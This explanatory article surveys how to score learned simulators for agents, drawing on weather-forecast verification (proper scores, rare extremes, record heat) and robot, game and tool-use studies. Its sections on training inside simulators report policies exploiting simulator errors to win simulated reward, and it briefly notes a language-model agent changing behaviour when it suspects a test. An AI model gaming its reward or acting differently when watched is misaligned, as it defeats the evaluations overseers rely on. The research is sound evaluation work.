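Weather centres score their forecasts every day, in quiet weather as well as storms, by rules they agreed on beforehand. This works well for everyday weather but less well for rare disasters, because there are few disasters to check forecasts against, and because some natural ways of scoring those forecasts make the worse one look better.

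### The daily routine

WMO (2023), a manual from the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization, sets common rules for checking forecasts. Each centre scores its forecasts separately for every 24 hours of lead time up to ten days, and for nine regions, such as the tropics and Asia. When a score requires a climatology, all centres use the same one, so none can improve its score by choosing an easier reference.

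Each centre compares its forecasts for the upper air with measurements from an agreed list of weather-balloon stations and with its own later estimate of the atmosphere. The estimate covers the whole globe, but the centre's own model helped to produce it. The choice of reference can change how the centres rank. For low-level tropical winds two days ahead, ECMWF has the smallest overall error against balloon measurements in the tropics, but not when each centre uses its own estimate. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, note that smoother estimates and forecasts can reduce the measured error. The warehouse engineers would have a similar problem if one model labelled both the simulated and the real videos. Any collision the model couldn't recognise would be missing from both sets of labels, so the simulator would seem to be right.

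For rain and wind near the ground, centres also count how often the forecast and the measurement passed a threshold, such as 50 mm of rain in a day. The manual requires counts rather than percentages so that readers can see how many cases there were.

ECMWF summarizes its forecast performance in eight headline scores. Four of them are lead times, such as the number of days until the anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height drops to 80%. Another is the share of temperature forecasts with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 degrees. Haiden and colleagues report that this share fell from about 7% to 3% in twenty years.

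A score can also improve because the weather was easier to predict that year. ECMWF therefore compares its forecasts with persistence, which assumes that the present weather will continue, and with forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with one unchanged version of its model. From 2022, the skill of rain forecasts from both the newer model and the unchanged one declined, so the likely cause was the weather rather than a fault in the newer model.

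### Testing a new version

Before adopting a new version of a model, ECMWF runs it on the same dates as the old one. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for its learned model AIFS compares two versions on forecasts from 180 starting times, two a day from January to March 2026. It scores them at ten lead times and in separate regions, against both estimates and observations, and marks the statistically significant differences.

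Such comparisons rarely favour the new version everywhere. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in November 2024, the ensemble's CRPS improved in 73% of the comparisons that Haiden and colleagues show, but results in the tropics were mixed. Despite the tests, forecasters noticed after the upgrade that the larger ensemble spread near the ground led some members to predict rather extreme weather, and the centre planned to reduce that spread.

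Users also do their own testing. Before the next upgrade, on 12 May 2026, they could try their software on test forecasts that ECMWF had been sending out since February. The learned model also needed adapting, because the upgraded physics-based system produces different starting states (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). So a learned model can get worse even when nobody changes it. Haiden and colleagues found that learned models tend to lose some of their lead over physics-based ones unless developers retrain them on recent data.

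### Scoring a one-in-a-hundred event

Suppose the new steering policy clips a shelf on one turn in a hundred, and the simulator assigns a probability $p$ to a clip on each turn. Let $o$ be 1 if the real robot clips a shelf on that turn and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$ over all turns, and lower is better.

A simulator that always predicts "no clip" is right on 99% of turns and scores 0.0100. One that gives every turn a 1% chance scores

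$$0.99 \times 0.01^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99^2 = 0.0099.$$

Neither forecast distinguishes dangerous turns from safe ones. The constant 1% forecast is the equivalent of climatology here, so its skill is zero by definition. Always predicting "no clip" has slightly negative skill, even though it is right 99% of the time.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. The CRPS is also proper, but some reasonable-looking scores are not. If the engineers averaged the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$, forecasting the true 1% chance of a clip would score 0.0198, while forecasting 0% would get a better score of 0.0100.

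For rare events, even a valuable forecast has a modest Brier skill. Suppose a better simulator gives 50 turns in every thousand a 16% chance of a clip and the rest a 0.2% chance, and eight of the ten clips happen on those 50 turns. The safety manager could prevent most of the collisions by slowing the robot on those 50 turns, yet the Brier score is 0.0087 and the skill is only 12%.

Measuring such a skill takes many cases. If clips happen on 1% of turns, the company needs about 3,000 real turns to see 30 clips, and a count of 30 would still fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.4%. A test of 300 turns has a one-in-twenty chance of including no clips.

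Weather forecasters get more cases by combining many places and days, but neighbouring stations and successive days are often affected by the same storm. WMO's manual therefore suggests estimating the uncertainty of a score by resampling blocks of three days instead of single days. Forecasters also include less extreme events. When ECMWF checks its index of extreme weather, it counts any value above the station's 95th percentile, which occurs on about one day in twenty, so it has plenty of cases but few of them are disasters.

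### Judging only the disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it, which favors forecasters who always give disaster a high chance. Suppose one simulator gives every turn a 90% chance of a clip and another gives every turn the correct 1%. On the turns that ended in a clip, the first has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.98, where lower is better. On all turns, the first scores 0.80, about eighty times the second's 0.0099.

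*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, calls this problem the forecaster's dilemma, after a 2017 paper by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues. Forecasters who know they will be judged only on disasters do best by exaggerating the risk. A proper score doesn't prevent this, because it is proper only when the choice of cases doesn't depend on the outcome. The warehouse company would make the same mistake if it checked only whether the simulator reproduced past collisions.

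Forecasters can avoid the problem by fixing a threshold in advance and scoring every day against it, whether or not anything extreme happened. To score intensity as well, they can use a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of the forecast above the threshold. They can also select the days on which the forecast predicted something extreme, since the forecast is known before the outcome.

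### Why blurred forecasts score well

Suppose a storm drops 50 mm of rain on one of ten towns in a row, and the forecast puts it one town too far east. The forecast is off by 50 mm in each of two towns, so its squared errors add up to 5,000. For a forecast of no rain anywhere, the total is 2,500. Forecasting 5 mm for all ten towns lowers the total to 2,250, although it gives no town any reason to prepare for a flood.

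Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It is one reason why models trained to minimise squared error produce smooth maps with weak extremes. In *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) trained such a model for the US weather agency NOAA. At longer lead times it located storms more accurately than the other models they tested, but it blurred the peaks and predicted rain amounts less well than NOAA's detailed physics-based model. They used the Fractions Skill Score, which compares the forecast and observed shares of a neighbourhood that get heavy rain, so it tolerates small errors of position. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports a similar weakness in AIFS, which places tropical cyclones much more accurately than the physics-based system but makes them too weak.

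Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of five learned models on atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast. Aurora had low errors for individual variables but was the worst of the five at producing recognisable atmospheric rivers. The detection methods were often designed for physics-based models, which may put learned ones at a disadvantage. In the warehouse, a simulator that shows a collision one second late is wrong both when the real load hits the shelf and when the simulated one does. A simulator that blurs the collision away could therefore score better on an image-by-image measure.

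### Weather outside the training data

Messori and colleagues found only a handful of studies that explicitly tested record-breaking events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest. It examines temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 records for the same place and calendar month. For 2020 alone, it counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

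Over all days, most of the learned models tested had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES did better than every learned model on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The learned models underestimated both the number of records and how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped. The models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

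Testing forecasts only on days when records were broken can favor models that overpredict extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast exceeded the old record, and HRES was still better.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that the comparison was unfair because a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record, whereas HRES predicts one possible outcome. On record-heat days, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error, even though both come from the same physics-based system.

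They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using two learned ones from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. The comparison covered all land areas in 2022 and lead times up to five days, and they fixed the thresholds in advance.

| Ensemble | Brier skill for heat records, three days ahead, relative to ECMWF's ensemble | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 0 | 39–45% |
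| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected physics-based ensemble predicted too many records. For every 100 records expected from its forecasts three days ahead, only 72 occurred, compared with about 95 to 97 for the learned ensembles. The Brier score includes these false alarms, so it shows a difference between ensembles that seem equally good when only missed records are counted.

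The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational estimate contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, which is night over most land. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again scored better, by 7 to 19%. Even so, about half of the records at those stations were hotter than any member of the learned ensembles had forecast.

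This is good evidence that learned ensembles can now beat a leading physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. But it covers only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that learned models have trouble extrapolating. Their objection also doesn't obviously explain the second test by Zhang and colleagues. HRES still did better than the learned models in that test, although a good forecast of the average should do well on cases selected by the forecast. For record cold and wind, the earlier study remains the best evidence, but it covers only models that make a single forecast.

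An event that breaks a local record may also resemble events from elsewhere in a global model's training data. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's maximum in the training data, and both GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues, whose work Messori and colleagues summarise, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. When Sun and colleagues trained the learned model FourCastNet without any strong tropical cyclones in a 2025 experiment, it struggled to predict Category 5 storms, the most powerful kind. A simulator trained on recordings from many warehouses might likewise predict a collision that has never happened in the warehouse where it is used, but it would be unwise to expect it to predict one that nobody has recorded anywhere.

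A correct forecast of a record can also be partly luck. In December 2022 an exceptionally sharp cold front crossed the US High Plains. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted its timing better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models missed how abruptly the temperature would fall. Russ Schumacher and colleagues, whose study the review also covers, suspect the learned models simply moved the front at the usual speed for such fronts. If so, they would have mistimed a front that really was slow.

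### A horizon for each extreme event

Some disasters can be predicted much further ahead than others. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (Yang, Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) measured this in a simulated two-dimensional turbulent flow. The extreme events were bursts in which the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins, entered its top 1%.

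A learned simulator trained on the flow made ensemble forecasts of 211 bursts from various starting times. Each burst's prediction horizon was the longest lead time at which the forecast of its peak still had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than a reference based on the flow's long-run behaviour. Horizons were measured in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a very small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Most bursts had horizons of one to two Lyapunov times, but a few could be predicted more than four ahead.

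Yang and colleagues could remove structures up to about 30% as wide as the whole flow from the starting state without changing the horizons much. The most predictable bursts tended to grow out of groups of vortices that held together for longer. In the warehouse, a slow sway of the whole stack might signal a collision ten seconds ahead, while a bin that suddenly slips might give almost no warning, so an average horizon for collisions would describe neither case.

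But Yang and colleagues scored only bursts that really happened, so false alarms didn't affect the results. A horizon of four Lyapunov times means that the simulator predicted a burst well that far ahead, not that anyone could have trusted the warning at the time. To find out whether the warnings could be trusted, they would also have to score the forecasts that weren't followed by a burst.

### What testers of agents could copy

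The warehouse company could adopt much of this routine immediately. Before the real turns, it can define what counts as a clip, choose the starting situations and record the simulator's predictions as probabilities. It can report results separately by rollout depth and type of turn, with the number of cases in each. It can also test each new version of the simulator on the same turns as the old one, and keep one version unchanged as a reference.

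To compute a Brier score or a skill horizon, however, the company needs real outcomes, which it already has for the old policy. It can hold back some recorded turns from training, simulate them with the old policy, and compare the results with what the robot did. With 3,000 such turns and a clip rate of 3%, it would have about 90 real clips to check against.

The new policy has no such record, so the company has to test it on real turns. At a clip rate of 1%, 3,000 turns would take about 17 hours of driving and produce about 30 clips. If the new policy clips a shelf only once in 10,000 turns, seeing 30 clips would take 300,000 turns, or about ten weeks of nonstop driving.

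## What changes when the simulated thing chooses its own actions?

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so a forecasting model's past accuracy is a good guide to its accuracy next week. An agent in a closed loop acts on every prediction the simulator makes, and a new agent chooses actions that the old one didn't. A simulator that was accurate for the old agent may therefore be inaccurate for the new one. If engineers also train or select agents inside the simulator, they tend to end up with agents that do better in the simulator than in reality.

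### How one error changes later actions

*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible. A forecast with enough authority changes what people do and therefore the outcome, unlike a forecast of a natural event. Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them, as when drivers avoid a road where a traffic jam was predicted.

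The warehouse could have this problem too. If the safety manager slows the robot on every turn where the simulator predicts a clip, that will prevent most of those clips and make the simulator's Brier score worse. To keep checking the simulator, the company would have to let the robot take some of those turns at full speed, perhaps with a foam load.

Feedback is faster within a single rollout. Suppose one simulated image shows the shelf 5 cm further away than it should be. The policy steers into the extra room, the next image shows the robot too close to the shelf, and the policy brakes hard. No robot in the training data braked hard in that position, so the simulator has to predict the result without a matching example. A language-model agent may even change its behaviour because something in the simulated output suggests it is being tested.

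### Actions missing from the recordings

The simulator learned from actions the old policy chose, but the test depends on actions the new policy prefers. This mismatch, the action-coverage gap, is easy to miss because a check on held-out recordings covers only the old policy's actions.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested a learned simulator of a computer game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's towers. The simulator predicted the right number of tower falls in games like those it had learned from, but 1.79 times the actual number in games played by a new policy. After 200 steps, its errors in predicting the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change. Training the simulator on recent games played by the policy as it developed reduced the ratio of predicted to actual tower falls from 1.79 to 1.16.

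In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) varied the gap deliberately. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a target, and a planner picks the push whose predicted video ends best. The team measured regret, the shortfall from the best available push, on a scale where a random push scores 1. When only 0.5% of the recorded pushes differed from a default push, regret was 0.73. Considering more than 16 candidate pushes didn't help. Adding 300 recordings of the missing pushes cut regret to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 more recordings from the original policy.

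In robotics the gap often makes agents look better than they are, because most recordings show people demonstrating a task successfully. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a video model produced a clean lift when its instruction described the robot failing to lift a milk carton. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two simulators overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made the differences between policies look smaller. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a standard simulator turned failed grasps into completed tasks, and its success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. Further training aimed at this fault reduced the error to 7.1 points. The last two studies compared the simulators with a physics engine, not real robots.

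More varied recordings help if they resemble what the tested policies do. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a simulator on a robot's unsupervised play, and the simulator's predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.88 across 18 policies. Recordings of people playing with the robot produced the worst simulator, possibly because people moved the robot in ways that no policy would.

### Why reweighting old recordings fails on long runs

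The company could try to avoid simulation altogether by estimating the new policy's performance from the old policy's recordings. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The standard method, importance weighting, counts a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. For a run of $H$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

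Suppose that at every step the old policy steers wide or tight with equal probability, while the new one steers wide 60% of the time. Each wide step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each tight step by 0.8. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight, which shows roughly how many recorded runs are worth one run of the new policy, grows quickly:

$$\text{one step: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2^2 + 0.8^2) = 1.04$$
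$$\text{200 steps: } 1.04^{200} \approx 2{,}550$$

The engineers learn about as much from 3,000 recorded turns as from a single turn driven by the new policy, because reweighting gives nearly all the weight to a handful of the recorded turns. If the new policy steers wide 90% of the time, then after only ten steps it takes about 140 recorded turns to match one driven by the new policy. If the new policy takes an action that the old policy never took, the recordings contain no examples of it to reweight.

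*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and proposed comparing how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids the long product. But those frequencies are hard to estimate from the old policy's data. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed that this method doesn't always reduce the variance for runs of fixed length, but also found conditions under which the variance grows far more slowly. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that under some assumptions the variance of ordinary importance weighting must grow at least exponentially.

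A learned simulator avoids the variance of importance weighting because it can generate any number of turns with the new policy, but it doesn't supply the information missing from the recordings. When the recordings are insufficient to estimate the new policy's failure rate, importance weighting at least reveals this through its enormous weights. A simulator produces a precise-looking failure rate whether or not the recordings are sufficient.

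Kim and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the simulator's measured error by a weight-based measure of how far a decision departs from the recordings. They trust the decision only if its predicted advantage is still large enough after accounting for this product. In the block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. However, each decision fixed one action for a whole video, so the weights never multiplied over successive choices as they would in a 200-step turn.

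### Picking the policy that looks best

Even errors that average zero cause trouble when somebody picks the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

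Suppose every version of the steering software clips a shelf on 3% of turns, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by about one percentage point in a random direction. The lowest estimate among three versions will average 2.15%, and the lowest among a hundred will average about 0.5%. Simulating more turns won't fix this, because the error comes from the simulator itself.

Short real tests have a similar problem. Kieto compared versions of a policy by playing 60 real games with each. The early version that looked best won 45% of those games, but 34% of 300 fresh ones. Fresh real games correct this overestimate, which new runs in the same simulator would repeat.

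### Training inside the simulator

Training changes the policy thousands of times, each time towards whatever the simulator rewards, so it can find errors in the simulator that an ordinary policy would rarely encounter. Researchers call this model exploitation. The simulator may also be wrong about a policy that engineers developed elsewhere and only test in it, but that policy hasn't adapted to the simulator's errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on simulated experience can keep the simulator's biases even after it stops using the simulator. Testing the policy in that same simulator would then hide those biases.

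Kieto trained policies entirely inside the simulator, in runs of 1,400 steps, and tested each update in real games. Within four to six updates, real wins repeatedly fell from about 30 in 60 to between zero and eight. None of the simulated measures gave a useful warning, and simulated reward correlated only 0.23 with real wins. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the simulator penalised deaths and overly favoured heroes who gained experience safely.

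Kieto prevented the collapse by removing the penalty for dying and keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. The simulator also kept training on the policy's latest real games. The final policy won 70% of 600 new real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also can't beat a copy of itself.

The final policy still played recklessly, dying 3.3 times for every kill. In the simulator, heroes died too rarely, by a factor of 2.4. Kieto infers that the policy learned its recklessness from the simulator but hasn't tested this by correcting the death rate. An earlier policy also already played much the same way. If the inference is right, a robot trained in a simulator where collisions are too rare might also learn to drive too close to the shelves.

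*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a simulator is nearly always exploitable, meaning that there are two policies where the one that scores higher in the simulator does worse in reality. In tasks with a finite number of states and actions, if engineers can adjust the policy continuously, such a pair exists unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or all policies tie, either in the simulator or in reality.

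The reversal may be tiny, so the paper also calculates when large ones are impossible. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and the transition error is $\delta$. If the effective length of the run is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, one policy can't score more than $\varepsilon$ points above another in the simulator and more than $\varepsilon$ points below it in reality. With an error of 0.001 and a tolerance of one point, the limit is about 32 steps, and doubling it requires cutting the error to a quarter. The formula comes from the improved simulation lemma, so it too describes the worst case.

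Exploitation can also be slight in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed arm swings itself upright, probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

### Was it the agent or the simulator?

Some agents use a learned simulator to compare possible actions before choosing one. When such an agent fails, engineers need to know whether to repair the simulator or the way the agent chooses. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that ordinary runs may not be enough to tell which, no matter how many there are.

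The proof uses a two-step task. In a warehouse version, the robot meets a fallen bin and can push on, go round it or back out. Pushing on always gets it stuck, and backing out always works. The robot's planner considers only pushing on and going round, and chooses to push on if the two look equally good. The simulator predicts that the robot will get stuck whatever it does, so the robot pushes on and gets stuck every time.

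If going round the bin would always have worked, the fault is in the simulator, because a correct one would have sent the robot that way. If going round never works, the fault is in the planner, because it never considered backing out. The recordings are identical in both cases. They contain only one action, pushing on, and the simulator predicts its outcome correctly. An investigator with only these recordings can't do better than chance at choosing between the two explanations.

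Making the robot go round the bin settles the question, although this may take many attempts if the result varies. More generally, engineers can run the policy that the agent would have chosen with a perfect simulator and compare its results with those of the actual policy and a near-optimal one. The uncertainty then shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Finding out what the agent would have chosen with a perfect simulator is the hard part. The team could do this in 400 artificial pairs of worlds, where targeted trials raised the share of correct explanations from 50.25% to 100%.

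Similarly, a failure in a simulated test may come from the policy or from the simulator. If the load clips a shelf in a rollout, the policy may have steered badly or the simulated floor may have been too slippery, and the rollout alone may not show which.

### Small errors that matter and large errors that don't

Zhu and colleagues also show that a simulator's accuracy doesn't determine whether a decision based on it is sound. Suppose passing an obstacle on the left works 50% of the time and passing on the right works 49%, but the simulator gives 51% for the right. An error of two percentage points reverses the choice, and any error, however small, could do the same if the true rates were close enough. But a simulator that always shows the wrong label on a bin has the largest possible transition error, yet gives every policy exactly the right score if the labels affect neither the robot's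 movements nor its reward.

The reversed choice does little harm here because the options were almost equally good. It can do more harm if small errors add up over a long run or if the planner reacts sharply to small differences. Zhu and colleagues construct a planner that loses a fixed amount no matter how small the simulator's error is.

One rule for using a simulator lets the agent depart from its usual action only if the predicted advantage exceeds the combined allowance for simulator error and sampling noise. Otherwise the agent keeps its usual action, and promising alternatives go on to real testing. Confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as much real evidence. In artificial worlds with 16 states, the rule cut harmful changes from 5.1% of requests to 0.3%.

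The team also tried the rule on language models that call software tools. A learned simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision to each call and predicted its consequences. The team then compared different rules for deciding whether to accept the revision. The table gives the average share of tasks completed correctly on three benchmarks.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's own call | 63.5% | 74.0% |
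| Always accept the revision | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Accept if repeated outputs agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always following the simulator was worse than ignoring it, while following it selectively was much better than either. But the rule for when to follow it depended on real outcomes, because the team set the rule's error allowance using the correct answers to a fifth of each benchmark's requests. The experiment also tested single revisions, not long rollouts. Zhu and colleagues warn that an error bound checked on one policy's actions may not hold for a policy that takes untested ones.

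### Convincing video and good decisions

The realism of a simulator's images is a poor guide to its decisions, though engineers often judge simulators by it. Within any one of Kim and colleagues' trained models, image accuracy had almost no correlation with regret (about −0.03). The 22% of decisions they trusted for having the most accurate video had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest. The standard simulator also produced more realistic videos than the version they had adjusted for better decisions, but its regret was 3.1 times higher. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that scores simulators by whether agents using them complete their tasks, likewise found that responding correctly to actions mattered more than visual quality.

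In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) looked for a link between a simulator's accuracy and its benefit to a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The benefit had no clear correlation with how well the simulator had learned the true causes of motion (−0.15 over ten training runs), and the runs with the largest one-step errors showed the largest gains. This is weak evidence, because safeguards stopped the simulator from changing the controller's preferred action, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to another component. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, the safeguards switched the simulator off in all ten runs, which was probably right because relying on it more heavily had made the results worse during development.

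Accuracy still matters. A perfect simulator would give perfect comparisons, and Kim and colleagues' test for trusting a decision includes the simulator's error. But that error has to be measured on the outcome that matters, for the actions being compared. In the warehouse, a blurred video that puts the load on the correct side of the upright is more useful than a sharp one that puts it on the wrong side.

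### Reruns and feedback

Unlike weather forecasters, people who test agents can rerun the real system from a chosen starting point. Kieto could save any moment of the real game and restore it exactly, and in all 99 tests the restored game continued identically. Kieto could therefore start the game and the simulator from the same state, give both the same actions and find the step where they began to differ. A warehouse robot is harder to reset, but engineers can put it back at the entrance to the aisle with the same load and try the actions missing from the recordings.

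Feedback can also keep a closed-loop rollout close to reality for longer than an open-loop one. Suppose that without steering, any drift from the robot's planned line would grow by 10% per step, and that at each step the policy steers back by a fifth of the current drift. Steering then reduces the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.9, so new errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 10 mm, as in the earlier table. The real and simulated robots steer toward the same line, so their paths stay close even though the simulator is slightly wrong at every step.

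Feedback can correct errors only while steering has its normal effect. If a wheel loses its grip or the stack starts to topple, the policy can no longer correct the robot's path or steady its load. Feedback can also magnify an error when the policy has to choose between two routes, because a difference of a few millimetres may send the real robot left of a fallen bin and the simulated one right.

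## Do learned simulators reproduce how robots and vehicles fail?

Several teams have compared learned simulators with real robots, and most report that the simulators predict well which policies succeed more often. The simulators are much worse at predicting how policies fail. In the most detailed comparison, seven simulators usually predicted failure at the wrong stage, and they underestimated how much a small change in the scene would hurt the robot's performance.

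### Agreement on success

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind tested its Veo simulator on eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team paired real runs with eight-second simulated runs that started from the same camera images, and people scored the simulated videos as success or failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates were lower than the real ones but rose with them.

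The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching real scenes. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would do the most harm and the toys the least. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across the conditions, although there were only a handful. The videos also suggested that many failures occurred because the policy reached for a more familiar object than the one it was told to pick up. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

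For the safety tests, the team kept only scenes where neither the image nor the instruction alone revealed the danger. In one, the robot was told to close a laptop and did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced this failure with props, as they did the contact with a human hand described earlier. But they don't report how many simulated hazards failed to appear with props, or how many real hazards the simulator missed, so finding no hazards in the simulator wouldn't rule out unsafe behaviour.

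WorldGym is a simulator that uses a language model to score its videos. The first version, described in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), underrated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overrated those whose actions didn't. It still ranked the tested policies correctly, but this bias could mislead anyone comparing an old policy with a new one whose actions are less like the training data. If the old steering software clips a shelf on 3% of turns and the new software on 4%, such a simulator might predict 4% for the old and 2% for the new.

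The later version, presented in *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), started from images taken by real robots. Its success rates correlated with real ones, at 0.78 according to PaperNotes' summary of the paper. The runs are short, at most 40 steps according to *World-Gymnast* (2026). One of WorldGym's test suites has 17 tasks with ten starting images each, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026). Ten runs of a policy that succeeds half the time can easily give a success rate of 30% or 70%, so even a very good simulator wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 on such a test.

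Wang and colleagues tested their Interactive World Simulator on longer runs. They ran several versions of four policies from 20 starting arrangements per task, both in the simulator and on a real robot. Three tasks lasted up to 200 steps, or about 20 seconds, and the fourth, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, lasted up to 600. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task. The simulated scores were slightly too high on every task except block pushing.

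Two limitations make the 600-step result less impressive. The score was the highest overlap between block and target at any point in the run, so simulator errors after that point could not lower it. All the starting arrangements also resembled the simulator's training data.

The highest correlations come from comparisons with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* gives the same two figures, based on eight policies and 4,188 simulated runs. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.986 for some of the leaderboard's policies. The people scoring Runway's simulated videos correctly identified the best and worst policies but misordered some of the six in between.

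A simulator can make such mistakes and still have a correlation near 1 if the policies differ greatly in ability. Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10%, 50%, 52%, 54%, 56%, 58%, 60% and 90%. If a simulator predicted these rates but reversed the order of the middle six, its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the real rates. A company choosing between two good versions of its software is usually comparing policies that are close in ability, like those middle six.

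These studies support using a simulator to rank policies, at least when the policies' performance isn't too close. They give less support for trusting the simulator's success rates, which were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Runway states that its study tests the order of policies, not their success rates.

### Why a wrong simulator can rank policies correctly

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, worked out when a simulator's errors are similar enough across policies to leave the ranking intact. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real expected return and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the simulator's figure for it. For two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

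$$\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]-\big[\hat{J}(\pi)-\hat{J}(\mu)\big]=\big[J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)\big]-\big[J(\mu)-\hat{J}(\mu)\big].$$

The left side is the error in the predicted gap between the policies, and the right side is the difference between the simulator's two errors.

To see when the two errors will be similar, Ariq and Ahmad break each one down into mistakes at single steps:

$$J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)=T\times\text{average of } b^{\pi}(s,a),$$
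$$b^{\pi}(s,a)=r-\hat{r}+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\hat{V}^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\hat{V}^{\pi}(s')\big).$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the run. The first part of $b$ is the error in the current step's reward. The second is the error from predicting the wrong next state $s'$, measured by how much it changes $\hat{V}$, the future reward the simulator predicts. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment, with later steps weighted less.

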